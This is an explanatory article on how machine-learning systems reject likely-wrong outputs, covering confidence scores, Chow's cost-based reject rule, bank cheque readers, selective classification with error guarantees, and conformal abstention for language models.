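# How AI systems detect and reject their own unreliable outputs

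## What a monitor that rejects outputs does, and how it is measured

A machine-learning model normally returns an output for every input, even when the output is likely to be wrong. A handwriting reader given a smudge still returns a digit, and a language model asked about a person who never existed may return a biography. Some AI systems therefore contain a monitor, a part that judges each output (or each input, before there is an output) and withholds outputs that are likely to be wrong. Withholding an output is called rejection, or usually abstention when the model itself declines to answer. The idea is older than modern neural networks. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites work from 1970 and attributes the renewed interest to the spread of applications, some in areas such as medical diagnosis, where a wrong prediction can do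 serious harm. Filters for harmful content differ from these monitors because they screen outputs for danger rather than for error.

### The parts of a monitored system

Sorting IT support requests is a simple example. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) uses a public collection of 47,837 short tickets that employees sent to a help desk. Each ticket belongs to one of eight categories, such as hardware, access or purchasing, and the system has to send it to the matching queue.

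The base model is the system whose outputs the monitor checks. Here it is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, which Gupta trained on the words and word pairs in 33,486 of the tickets. For a new ticket, it computes a probability for each of the eight categories and outputs the most probable one. That category's probability is also the confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the output is correct. The threshold is the score below which the system rejects an output. Gupta tried five thresholds on a separate set of 4,784 tickets and chose 0.60, which had the lowest cost assuming that a misrouted ticket costs five times as much as having a person sort it. A ticket that scores 0.60 or more goes straight to its queue, and the system rejects the output for any other ticket. The fallback is what happens after a rejection. Here, a member of staff reads the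 ticket and routes it by hand, while other systems switch to a simpler controller or give no answer.

Gupta tested the system on 9,567 further tickets that had played no part in the training or in the choice of threshold.

| Threshold | Tickets delivered to a queue | Errors among delivered tickets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.3% |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 3.2% |
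| 0.80 | 48.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 0.6% |

Every row uses the same base model. Raising the threshold changes which of the model's outputs reach a queue, but does not make it better at sorting tickets. People route the remaining tickets, and Gupta's cost figures assume that they always do so correctly, which is optimistic.

### Confidence estimation, selective prediction and the monitor

Confidence estimation produces a number for each output. Selective prediction is a policy of answering only some inputs to lower the error rate on those inputs. Writers on the subject often conflate the two. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) describe a typical selective prediction policy for language models in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They set a target error rate, take a set of questions with known answers, and choose the loosest threshold that keeps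 the error rate among the answered questions within the target. This policy uses a confidence score, but the same score could instead be shown to users without withholding any answers.

The monitor decides whether to deliver or reject an output. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) represents the system as a pair (f, g). The classifier f produces an output f(x) for the input x, and the selection function g, which is the monitor, returns 1 or 0. If g(x) = 1, the system delivers f(x), and if g(x) = 0, it returns "don't know". This definition doesn't require g to use a confidence score, and some monitors don't use one.

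*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three such monitors, built around a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path for which engineers designed the system. The second measures the picture's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, visual complexity), and rejects the picture if any of the four is extreme compared with the training pictures. The third checks the values in the layer just before the network's output, and rejects the output if they fall outside the range recorded for correct detections. None of the monitors sets a threshold on the network's confidence, and the position check does not use the picture.

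### Internal and external monitors

A monitor is internal if it is part of the base model and external if it is separate. Hendrickx and colleagues classify monitors more finely, by how data flows during prediction.

A separated rejector, at the external end, shares no information with the base model and usually filters inputs before they reach it. Engineers can add one to any existing model, and it saves computation because the base model never processes rejected inputs. However, it can't take into account where the base model tends to go wrong. An integrated rejector, at the internal end, is a single model with rejection as one more possible output. Training it to predict and reject together can improve both, but this may require a new learning algorithm, and the rejector doesn't carry over to other models. A dependent rejector lies between the two and bases its decision on the base model's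 output or internal state. Gupta's threshold is a dependent rejector. Its rule is outside the base model, but all its evidence comes from inside, so it belongs with the internal monitors in any comparison of evidence.

Monitors for language models span the same range. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes models trained to write "I don't know", small classifiers that use a model's inner activations to predict whether its answer will be right, and set-ups in which a second language model checks the first model's answer.

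The source of a monitor's evidence matters most when something disturbs the base model. On ordinary test pictures, the activation monitor of Dario and colleagues caught about as many errors as the picture-property monitor, with fewer than half the false alarms. The researchers then added heavy random noise, and the runway detector failed on 81.6% of the pictures. The activation monitor caught only a small part of those failures (4.7% of all pictures) because the noise had disrupted the signals it reads. The picture-property monitor caught all of them, but only by rejecting every picture, including the 18.4% that the detector had got right.

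### Two reasons to reject

Hendrickx and colleagues describe two types of rejection, ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, each for a different situation in which a base model is likely to be wrong.

In an ambiguous region, the model cannot recover the true relation between input and answer, even with more training data of the same kind. Sometimes the input does not determine the answer. For example, a ticket that reads only "please help" could belong in several queues, and identical tickets may well have gone to different ones. Hendrickx and colleagues also call a region ambiguous when the relation is definite but the model is the wrong kind to capture it, as when a model that can only draw straight boundaries has to separate two groups along a curve.

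Novelty means the input is unlike the training data, or out-of-distribution. The training set may have lacked that situation, a sensor may have broken, the world may have changed since training, or someone may have designed the input to deceive the model. More training data can help if it covers the new cases.

A monitor that is good at rejecting ambiguous inputs may fail to reject unfamiliar ones, and vice versa. An ordinary classifier learns how likely each answer is given the input, but not how common that sort of input was in training. Its confidence can therefore show that an input lies near the border between two categories, but it is a poor guide to whether the input belongs to any of them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to read handwritten digits that had very low uncertainty on some pictures of clothing. Models of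 the training data itself can flag unfamiliar inputs, but most carry no information about which familiar inputs are hard.

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output. When Dario and colleagues added moderate fog to their pictures, the runway detector was wrong on 26.1% of them, while the picture-property monitor rejected nearly 79%. The monitor correctly flagged foggy pictures as unfamiliar, but it also rejected many that the detector had handled correctly. Testers therefore have to decide in advance whether they are measuring how well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs or how well it detects errors.

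### Counting errors caught and outputs lost

Suppose a base model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a monitor rejects 80 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones.

| | Delivered | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The 20 wrong outputs that the monitor accepts are missed errors, and the 90 correct outputs that it rejects are false alarms. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system delivers an output, here 830 out of 1,000, or 83%. Selective risk is the error rate among the delivered outputs, here 20 out of 830, or 2.4%. The error rate without the monitor was 10%, so rejecting about a sixth of the outputs reduced it by about three quarters.

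Although the monitor catches 80% of the wrong outputs and rejects only 10% of the right ones, more than half of its rejections (90 of 170, or 53%) are false alarms, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. The share of false alarms would be higher with a better base model. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the same monitor would reject 8 wrong outputs and 99 right ones, and 93% of its rejections would be false alarms. Similarly, in Gupta's ticket system, at the threshold of 0.60, the base model had correctly sorted about 60% of the tickets that the system passed to staff.

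Published figures use different denominators, so it helps to check which one. The same result for the ticket system can be reported as errors falling to 5.0% of delivered tickets or to 3.5% of all tickets. Safety engineers often use all inputs as the denominator. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced three measures that Dario and colleagues apply as shares of all inputs: safety gain (errors caught), residual hazard (errors missed) and availability cost (false alarms). In the 1,000-output example, these are 8%, 2% and 9%.

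That way of counting can make a monitor look better than it is. With all three of their monitors switched on, Dario and colleagues caught errors on 9.7% of the ordinary test pictures and missed them on 10.5%, stopping nearly half of the detector's failures. But the monitors also rejected 31.1% of all pictures by false alarm. Coverage therefore fell to 59%, while the error rate among the delivered pictures fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Selective risk falls only to the extent that a monitor rejects wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones, and here the two rates were close, at 48% and 39%.

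These counts also leave out errors made by the fallback. If a person handles the 170 rejected cases in the example and gets 5% of them wrong, that adds eight or nine errors to the 20 that the monitor missed, so the whole system makes about 29. The counts don't cover models that abstain by themselves, either. Testers can mark an output rejected by an external monitor as right or wrong, but a language model that writes "I don't know" leaves no answer to mark. Wen and colleagues sort such cases by whether the question had an answer, and treat abstention on an answerable question as excessive caution. That convention is reasonable, but it groups questions the model would have got right with questions it would have got wrong.

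### Ranking and calibration

Coverage and selective risk describe a monitor at one threshold. Researchers most often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge a confidence score before choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked right output scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right outputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The right output scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a score with no information.

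The AUROC can hide errors at the top of the ranking because it averages over all pairs. If 90 of 100 wrong outputs score below all 900 right ones and the other 10 score above them all, the AUROC is 0.90. Yet no threshold removes those 10 errors without also removing every right output. Once the other 90 are gone, stricter thresholds raise the error rate, from 1.1% at 91% coverage to 2% at 50% coverage. Phillips and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a small language model, Ministral 8B, on biomedical questions. Scores based on how widely the model's possible answers were spread brought the error rate among answered questions down to 15% only at very low coverage, because the model gave some of its wrong answers with little sign of uncertainty. Measures that sum selective risk over all thresholds reflect such errors more directly.

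Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct. To check it, testers group outputs by confidence and measure the accuracy of each group. Among outputs with a confidence of about 0.7, about 70% should be correct. If only 50% are, the model is overconfident in that range. The common summary measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

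A score can pass this test perfectly and still be useless for rejection. If each of the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example had a confidence of 0.90, the calibration error would be zero, because exactly 90% of them are right. But a threshold of 0.90 or lower would deliver every output, and a higher one would reject every output. The AUROC would be 0.5, since every pair is a tie. Gupta found this problem with the language model GPT-4o-mini. After seeing 24 sorted examples, it gave every ticket in a test of 1,000 a confidence of 1.0 and was right on 45.9% of them. A standard correction, fitted on other tickets, changed every 1.0 to 0.48. This reduced the calibration error from 0.541 to 0.021, but the AUROC stayed at 0.500.

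A badly calibrated score can still separate right outputs from wrong ones. If every right output scores 0.2 and every wrong one 0.1, the scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.15 would remove all the errors. For this reason, Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that a confidence score rank outputs coherently. Calibration methods can even make the ranking worse. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested popular calibration methods on image classifiers and found most of them useless or harmful for telling right outputs from wrong. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards less extreme probabilities, cut one network's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.819 on a standard set of small photographs.

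Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is more useful in deployment than the AUROC, a measure of ranking. They reviewed nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and criticize all nine for not giving a calibration figure. Their case is good when a person or another program takes the score at face value, or when an operator computes the threshold from the costs of an error and a rejection. If the operator instead sets the threshold by trial on labelled examples, as Gupta did for the ticket classifier, ranking is what matters.

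## Bank cheque readers: rejecting when an error costs more than a delay

In the 1950s, office-machine makers were trying to build machines that could read cheques. A misread digit could put the wrong amount through unnoticed, which was worse than the delay of having a clerk read a cheque the machine had rejected. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation and later at IBM, worked out when such a machine should reject a cheque. Chow's two papers on the question, from 1957 and 1970, appear in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

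The 1957 paper considers a machine that reads numerals and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink. A read head turns each character into an electrical signal, and the machine compares samples of that signal with the ideal signal for each possible character. Worn printing and electrical noise mean the match is rarely exact. One simple safeguard is to reject a character whenever the second-best match is too close to the best. Chow instead derived the best possible rule by assigning a cost to each outcome.

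### Chow's rule

Let a correct answer cost W_c, a rejection W_r and an error W_e, with W_c < W_r < W_e. Let p be the probability, given the signal, that the most probable character is the right one. If the machine answers, it pays W_c with probability p and W_e with probability 1 − p. If it rejects, it pays W_r whatever the character was. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as rejecting when

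p·W_c + (1 − p)·W_e ≤ W_r.

Subtracting W_c from both sides gives

(1 − p)(W_e − W_c) ≤ W_r − W_c,

and dividing by W_e − W_c gives

1 − p ≤ t, where t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c).

So the machine should answer when p is at least 1 − t and reject otherwise. When it answers, it should give the most probable character, since any other would be more likely to be wrong. Each decision affects only the cost of its own character, so minimizing the expected cost for each character also minimizes the average cost.

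Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a rejection costs 1 and an error costs 20. Then t is 1/20, and the machine should answer only when p is at least 0.95. At p = 0.97, answering costs 0.6 on average, less than a rejection. At p = 0.90, it costs 2, more than a rejection. If an error cost only 2, the threshold for p would fall to 0.5, and a machine choosing between two characters would never need to reject, because the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5.

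The single threshold works only if all errors have the same cost. Chow's first paper also covers unequal costs. For example, reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. The machine must then calculate the expected cost of each possible answer and the cost of rejecting, and choose the option with the lowest.

An operator who can't estimate the cost of an error may still be able to say what error rate is tolerable. Chow proved that the same rule gives the fewest rejections for any given error rate. If another rule accepted one character with p = 0.90 and rejected another with p = 0.96, swapping the two decisions would lower the expected number of errors without changing the number of rejections. Chow's rule never accepts a character with a lower p than one it rejects, so no such swap can improve it.

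### How errors trade against rejections

In a 1970 paper, Chow examined how many rejections it takes to avoid one error. Suppose an operator raises the threshold slightly from 0.95. The machine now also rejects characters that each had about a 0.95 probability of being read correctly. Out of 1,000 such characters, it would have read about 950 correctly and misread about 50. With the costs above, avoiding 50 errors saves 1,000 and the extra rejections cost 1,000, so the operator gains nothing by raising the threshold.

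Rejecting a further small share of characters lowers the error rate by t times that share, so a graph of the error rate against the rejection rate has a slope of −t at each point. (Chow counts errors as a share of all characters, including rejected ones.) The first rejections prevent the most errors because they remove the most doubtful characters. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, avoiding one error takes two further rejections. At 0.95 it takes 20, and at 0.99 it takes 100.

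In one of Chow's examples, two equally common characters produce signals that overlap over part of their range. Within the overlap, the more likely character is correct two-thirds of the time. A machine that always answers gets 12.5% of all characters wrong. Rejecting every character in the overlap removes all of these errors, but that is 37.5% of all characters, or three rejected for each error avoided.

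The slope also makes it possible to calculate the error rate without finding any errors. Write R(s) for the share of characters rejected when the threshold is 1 − s. Adding up the errors that remain gives

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s).

The minus sign is there because R falls as s rises. In practice, this means adding up the chance of error, 1 − p, for each accepted answer. If a machine reads 600 characters with p = 0.99, 300 with p = 0.97 and 100 with p = 0.80, it should make about 6 + 9 + 20 = 35 errors. If it rejects the last 100, about 15 remain. Chow thought this useful because finding real errors usually takes human inspection, while a machine can count its own rejections. Comparing the calculated curve with a measured one would also show whether the assumed probabilities were accurate.

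### The AT&T cheque reader

*Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, 1997) describes a neural-network cheque reader from AT&T Labs. A bank began using it in June 1996, in machines made by NCR. It read only the amount written in numerals, not the amount written in words.

The numerals were hard to find on business cheques, which had no standard layout, and hard to read on personal cheques, which were mostly handwritten. The reader therefore considered many possibilities before choosing an amount. It first marked the areas of the cheque that might contain the amount and gave each a penalty based on features such as its size and position. It then cut the writing in each area into pieces of ink and listed the ways of grouping them into characters, since a digit might be broken into two pieces. A neural network called LeNet-5 gave each group a penalty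 for each of 95 printable characters and for a "junk" class, which covered badly formed characters and wrongly cut ones. Finally, a grammar removed every sequence that was not a valid amount, and the reader added up the penalties for each remaining sequence and chose the one with the lowest total.

That total could not serve as a confidence score, because untidy writing raises the penalty of every reading, including the right one. The system instead compared the best reading with its rivals on the same cheque:

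confidence = e^(−penalty of the best reading) / sum of e^(−penalty) over all readings.

Suppose the readings of one cheque have penalties of 1, 3 and 5, which gives the best reading a confidence of 0.87. On a second, untidier cheque the penalties are 4, 9 and 10. Its best reading fits the ink less well than the first cheque's did, but has a confidence of 0.99 because the gap between its penalty and the others is larger. With a threshold of 0.95, the system would accept the second cheque and send the first to a human operator. There is some reason to treat the confidence as an estimated probability, because training increased a closely related ratio that uses the correct amount in place of the best reading.

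By the bank's standard, a cheque reader would pay for itself if it read half of all cheques with an error rate below 1%, even if it left the rest to operators. The developers described this threshold as 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong, and their system reached it on a representative mixture of business and personal cheques. They also tested the system and its predecessor on 646 machine-printed business cheques.

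| Cheques and system | Read correctly | Rejected | Misread | Misread among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and personal, new system | 50% | 49% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Machine-printed business, previous system | 68% | 31% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Machine-printed business, new system | 82% | 17% | 1% | 1.2% |

The last column divides the number of misread cheques by the number accepted, and is approximate because the published figures are rounded. On business cheques, the new system made about as many errors as the old one but left operators little more than half as many cheques to handle. The developers credited a larger network trained on more data, better use of the grammar, and a design that was easier to adjust. With the error rate held fixed, the better base model mainly reduced rejections.

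At the break-even level, the reader handled about 50 cheques without an operator for each one it misread. Ignoring the price of the machine and the operators' own mistakes, it saved money only if a misread cheque cost less than about 51 manual readings. At the ratio of 20 used earlier, 100 mixed cheques would cost the equivalent of 49 manual readings for the rejections and 20 for the error, or 69 in total, against 100 for reading them all by hand.

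Rejection suited cheque reading for several reasons. A bank could estimate what it cost to read a cheque manually and to correct a wrong amount. In many other uses, someone has to decide how to weigh errors against rejections, as test designers do when they set a penalty for a language model's wrong answers. The inputs were also fairly stable, with a small set of characters and strict rules for what counts as an amount. This stability mattered because the confidence score compared readings only with each other. If the system had missed the area containing the amount, every reading on its list would have been wrong, but one could still have scored far above the others. Finally, banks already read cheques manually, so an operator could read a rejected one a little later, and the delay did little harm.

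### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow's rule is optimal if p is the true probability of a correct answer. To calculate p, Chow needed to know how often each character occurs and how likely it is to produce each possible signal. Chow conceded in 1957 that realistic noise statistics are hard to obtain, and in 1970 that designers seldom know the underlying distributions completely. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes these probabilities as especially hard to estimate with deep networks.

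*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold p is on. If the threshold is 0.80, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A mistake in estimating p therefore matters only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side. Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.95 to outputs that are right only 80% of the time. If an error costs 20, the system delivers these outputs at an average cost of 4 each, when rejecting them would cost 1 each.

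Scores that are too low also cost money. In Gupta's ticket classifier, an error cost five times as much as a rejection, so Chow's rule would put the threshold at 0.80. But the cheapest threshold in Gupta's trial was 0.60. According to the published figures, the classifier had correctly sorted about 88% of the tickets scoring between 0.60 and 0.80, which is above the 80% needed to justify delivering them. If a manual sort costs 1, the total for 100 tickets comes to about 47 at a threshold of 0.60 and about 56 at 0.80. Chow's reasoning still held, but it requires the probability that an answer is correct, and the scores in this range understated it.

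The usual remedy is to keep the costs and choose the threshold from measured results. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend this for two-class problems when the probabilities are estimates. The method they favour uses the three costs and the classifier's measured true and false positive rates to find the threshold with the lowest total cost. With exact probabilities, it gives the same answer as Chow's rule. Tortorella (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, compared the two methods in experiments and found Chow's rule inappropriate when the probability estimates were unreliable. Later methods for choosing a threshold from labelled examples add a statistical guarantee on the error rate.

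A single threshold may not be enough if the scores are wrong by different amounts for different classes. If a score of 0.95 means a 99% chance of being right for a zero but only 90% for a seven, any single threshold will reject too many zeros or accept too many sevens. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds don't fix cases where a wrong output scores higher than a right one in the same class. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) counts such ranking errors separately from errors in approximating the true probabilities, though it notes that a better approximation tends to improve the ranking too when the score is the network's own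 top probability.

Chow's method of calculating the error rate without labels also gives too low a figure when the system is overconfident. Fukunaga and Kessell found this in a 1972 paper, also reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. They used simulated data for which they knew the general form of the distributions and had to estimate only the parameters from samples. Even then, the error rate calculated from the rejections was lower than the real one, and the result depended on the number of samples per measured feature. An operator who wants to know how many errors are getting through therefore still needs people to check some of the accepted outputs.

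## Image classifiers: rejecting by confidence with a guaranteed error rate

Gupta chose the ticket classifier's threshold by trying several on labelled examples and keeping the cheapest. A threshold chosen this way may have done well on those examples partly by luck, so the error rate can be higher on new inputs. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv published a method that accounts for this luck. An operator sets a target error rate for a trained image classifier, and the method looks for a threshold that keeps the error rate of the delivered outputs within that target, with a small, stated chance of failure.

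### The softmax score

The last layer of an image classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each category. A function called softmax turns these logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_j = e^(z_j) / sum of e^(z_k) over all categories k,

where z_j is the logit for category j. Suppose the categories are cat, dog and fox. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give cat a softmax value of 0.94, while logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 give it only 0.51. The classifier outputs "cat" both times, and the largest softmax value is its confidence score. As in the AT&T cheque reader, the score depends on how far the best answer is ahead of its rivals.

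Geifman and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation for why this score works, but they gave an informal one. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, they recorded the average activity of the 128 units in the second-to-last layer. The units that respond to an 8 were much more active when the network correctly classified an 8 than when it misclassified another digit as an 8. Wrong outputs therefore tend to come with weaker activity in the relevant units, and so with a lower softmax value.

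### Searching for a threshold

The method needs a calibration set, which is a set of m labelled images that played no part in training the classifier. The operator also chooses the target error rate r* and the permitted chance of failure δ. The search then runs as follows:

1. Sort the calibration images by confidence and take the middle image's score as the first threshold.
2. Count the images that score at least the threshold (n) and the errors among them (e).
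3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate among such images.
4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold, which accepts more images. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, halving the remaining range each time, for about log₂ m rounds.

The bound in step 3 is the value of b that solves

Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summing over j from 0 to e.

The left side is the binomial probability of finding e or fewer errors in n images if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were any higher, this probability would be below δ. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. For 1,000 accepted images and a δ of 0.001, b is then 0.69%, so 1,000 images without an error aren't enough to guarantee an error rate of 0.5% at that δ. Larger samples give tighter bounds. With a δ of 0.05, an observed error rate of 1% gives a bound of 2.1% for 500 images and 1.3% for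 5,000.

Each threshold the method tries is another opportunity for a lucky result, so it divides δ by the number of rounds. This keeps the probability that any of the bounds fails to at most δ. A calibration set of 25,000 images needs 15 rounds, so if δ is 0.001, each bound can have at most a 1 in 15,000 chance of failing.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used these values on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They calibrated on about 25,000 images and tested on another 25,000 or so. The table gives their results for the ResNet-50 network. In the top-5 task, an output counts as right if the correct category is among the network's five most probable.

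| Task | Target error rate | Error rate on test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 | 1% | 0.9% | 38.1% |
| Top-5 | 2% | 1.9% | 59.4% |
| Top-5 | 5% | 4.6% | 88.5% |
| Single answer | 2% | 1.6% | 25.9% |
| Single answer | 5% | 4.7% | 48.8% |
| Single answer | 10% | 9.9% | 65.0% |

The paper's best-known result, a guaranteed 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage, is for the top-5 task. When the network had to give a single answer, it answered only about a quarter of the images at the same target. Across three image collections and two types of network, the test error stayed below the target in all 38 reported trials. The coverage figures are now dated, since a better classifier can answer more images at the same target. In 2017, ResNet-50 already reached 59.4% coverage, compared with 53.5% for the older VGG-16 network.

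The bound holds even if the confidence score is poor. A score that ranks many errors near the top mainly reduces coverage, but it can also prevent the search from finding a threshold that meets the target.

### Training the rejection decision

The 2017 method adds a threshold to a network that has already learned to classify every image. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trained the classifier and the rejection decision together. They compare this to an exam in which students must answer five of ten questions, each on a different topic. A student who knows the rule in advance can concentrate on the five easiest topics.

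SelectiveNet is a single network with three outputs, or heads. The prediction head classifies the image, and the selection head produces a number g(x) between 0 and 1 that determines whether the system delivers the prediction. The operator chooses a target coverage c, and training minimizes

selective risk + λ · max(0, c − coverage)².

During training, both quantities use g(x) as a weight, so an image with a g(x) of 0.2 counts as one-fifth accepted. The network can lower the selective risk by classifying better or by reducing g(x) for images it gets wrong. The second term is a penalty that grows as coverage falls below c, which stops the network from rejecting nearly everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32, which was large enough to keep coverage near the target.

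The third, auxiliary head is used only during training. It classifies all the training images regardless of g(x), and its loss makes up half of the total. Without it, the network would concentrate on a fraction c of the images before learning useful visual features, and would overfit to the wrong images.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a network trained for 70% coverage accepted 77% of the test images. The researchers corrected this by resetting the threshold on g(x) with a separate set of images. These images did not need labels because coverage doesn't depend on which outputs are right. At 90% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate was 2.43%, against 2.89% for a softmax threshold on an ordinary network. At 70% coverage, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%, or about 22 and 29 errors in 7,000 accepted images. On photographs of house numbers, SelectiveNet showed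 no gain at 95% coverage and a modest one at lower coverage.

A separate training run for each coverage level, which would take a lot of compute, may not be necessary. A network trained for 80% coverage and reset to 90% did as well as one trained for 90%. SelectiveNet controls coverage but does not guarantee an error rate. An operator can get that guarantee by running the 2017 search on g(x).

### Conformal prediction

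Conformal prediction gives another kind of guarantee, based on an argument about ranks. Suppose a researcher has 99 labelled images and gives each a nonconformity score, which is high when the true label fits the classifier's output badly. A common score is 1 minus the softmax value of the true label. A 100th image then arrives. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case it is no higher than the 90th lowest of the 99 known scores.

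Suppose the 90th lowest score is 0.75. The researcher doesn't know the new image's true label, but can list every label that would score 0.75 or less, meaning every label with a softmax value of at least 0.25. If the classifier gives 0.94 to "cat", the list contains only "cat". If it gives 0.48 to "cat" and 0.40 to "dog", the list contains both. Such lists contain the true label at least 90% of the time, however bad the classifier is, though a bad one produces longer lists. In general, for n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.

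A system could answer only when the list has a single label, but the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to those answers alone. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images have single-label lists. The guarantee allows about 100 misses, and if all of them fall among the 800, the system is wrong on 12.5% of its answers.

### Conformal abstention for language models

Listing every acceptable answer is impractical for a language model that writes free text, because many sentences can express the same answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, reviews 106 studies that apply conformal methods to language models. It puts methods that decide whether to answer at all in a separate group, called conformal abstention.

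Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, tested one such method with Google's Gemini Pro. The model writes several answers to each question and then judges which of them agree. An answer's score is the number of others that agree with it, and the system delivers the highest-scoring answer if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers use n questions with known answers and count the wrong answers that the system would deliver, e. They choose the lowest threshold for which

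(e + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 covers the case where the next question also gets a wrong answer. With 999 calibration questions and an α of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. If the next question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the system has at most a 5% chance of delivering a wrong answer to it.

This reasoning works because raising the threshold never increases the number of wrong answers delivered. The error rate among delivered answers can rise or fall, since a stricter threshold may also remove right answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes this as a general feature of selective answering. The 5% limit above is therefore a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers only a fifth of the questions, a quarter of its answers could be wrong.

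Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the error rate among delivered answers is more useful, because users can already see whether the system has answered. They start from Bayes' rule:

P(correct | answered) = P(answered | correct) · P(correct) / P(answered).

For example, suppose a model would be right on half of all questions. If the system answers 40% of all questions, including 60% of those the model would get right, then 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4, or 75%, of its answers are correct. Xu and colleagues use conformal arguments to bound the two probabilities of answering. They estimate P(correct) from the share of correct answers in the calibration set, so the bound is less reliable when that set is small. With a confidence score based on the model's internal activity, an average of 75.0% of delivered answers were correct across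 six sets of questions, the best result among the methods they compared. An operator can use a guarantee to know what error rate to expect, but needs a better model or a better score to lower it.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the binomial bound directly to language models. In a test on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with the error rate limited to 15%, the system returned 85% of the correct answers given by the model Qwen2.5-14B.

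Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, aimed for a much lower error rate. They used 2,326 answers from five related models to 500 competition mathematics problems; 4.26% of the answers were wrong. They tested 23 rules for deciding whether to deliver an answer, and the rules with the highest coverage had a model solve the problem again several times and compare the results. With a target of 1.5%, the system delivered 76.1% of answers on average, and the error rate on held-out answers was below the target in all 15 splits of the data. Rules based on the models' own confidence never passed the binomial test.

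The test requires a lot of data because Lee and colleagues divide a δ of 0.05 among the 23 rules. To pass at 1.5%, even a rule that made no errors would have to deliver at least 406 calibration answers. At 0.5%, it would need 1,224, and a rule passed in only five of the 15 splits. The test also assumes that the answers are independent, but all five models could get the same hard problem wrong. When the researchers counted each problem only once, the bounds on the error rate widened.

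### What the guarantee covers

The binomial and conformal guarantees differ in what is random. For the binomial method, *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) states that the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. If many operators each drew their own set, at most a share δ of them would get a threshold with a true error rate above the target. The basic conformal guarantee holds on average over both calibration sets and new inputs, so one operator's threshold can give an error rate above the limit if other possible calibration sets would have given safer thresholds.

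Both kinds of guarantee describe an average over inputs like those in the calibration set. They don't give the probability that a particular answer is correct, and the error rate may be much higher for some kinds of input than for others.

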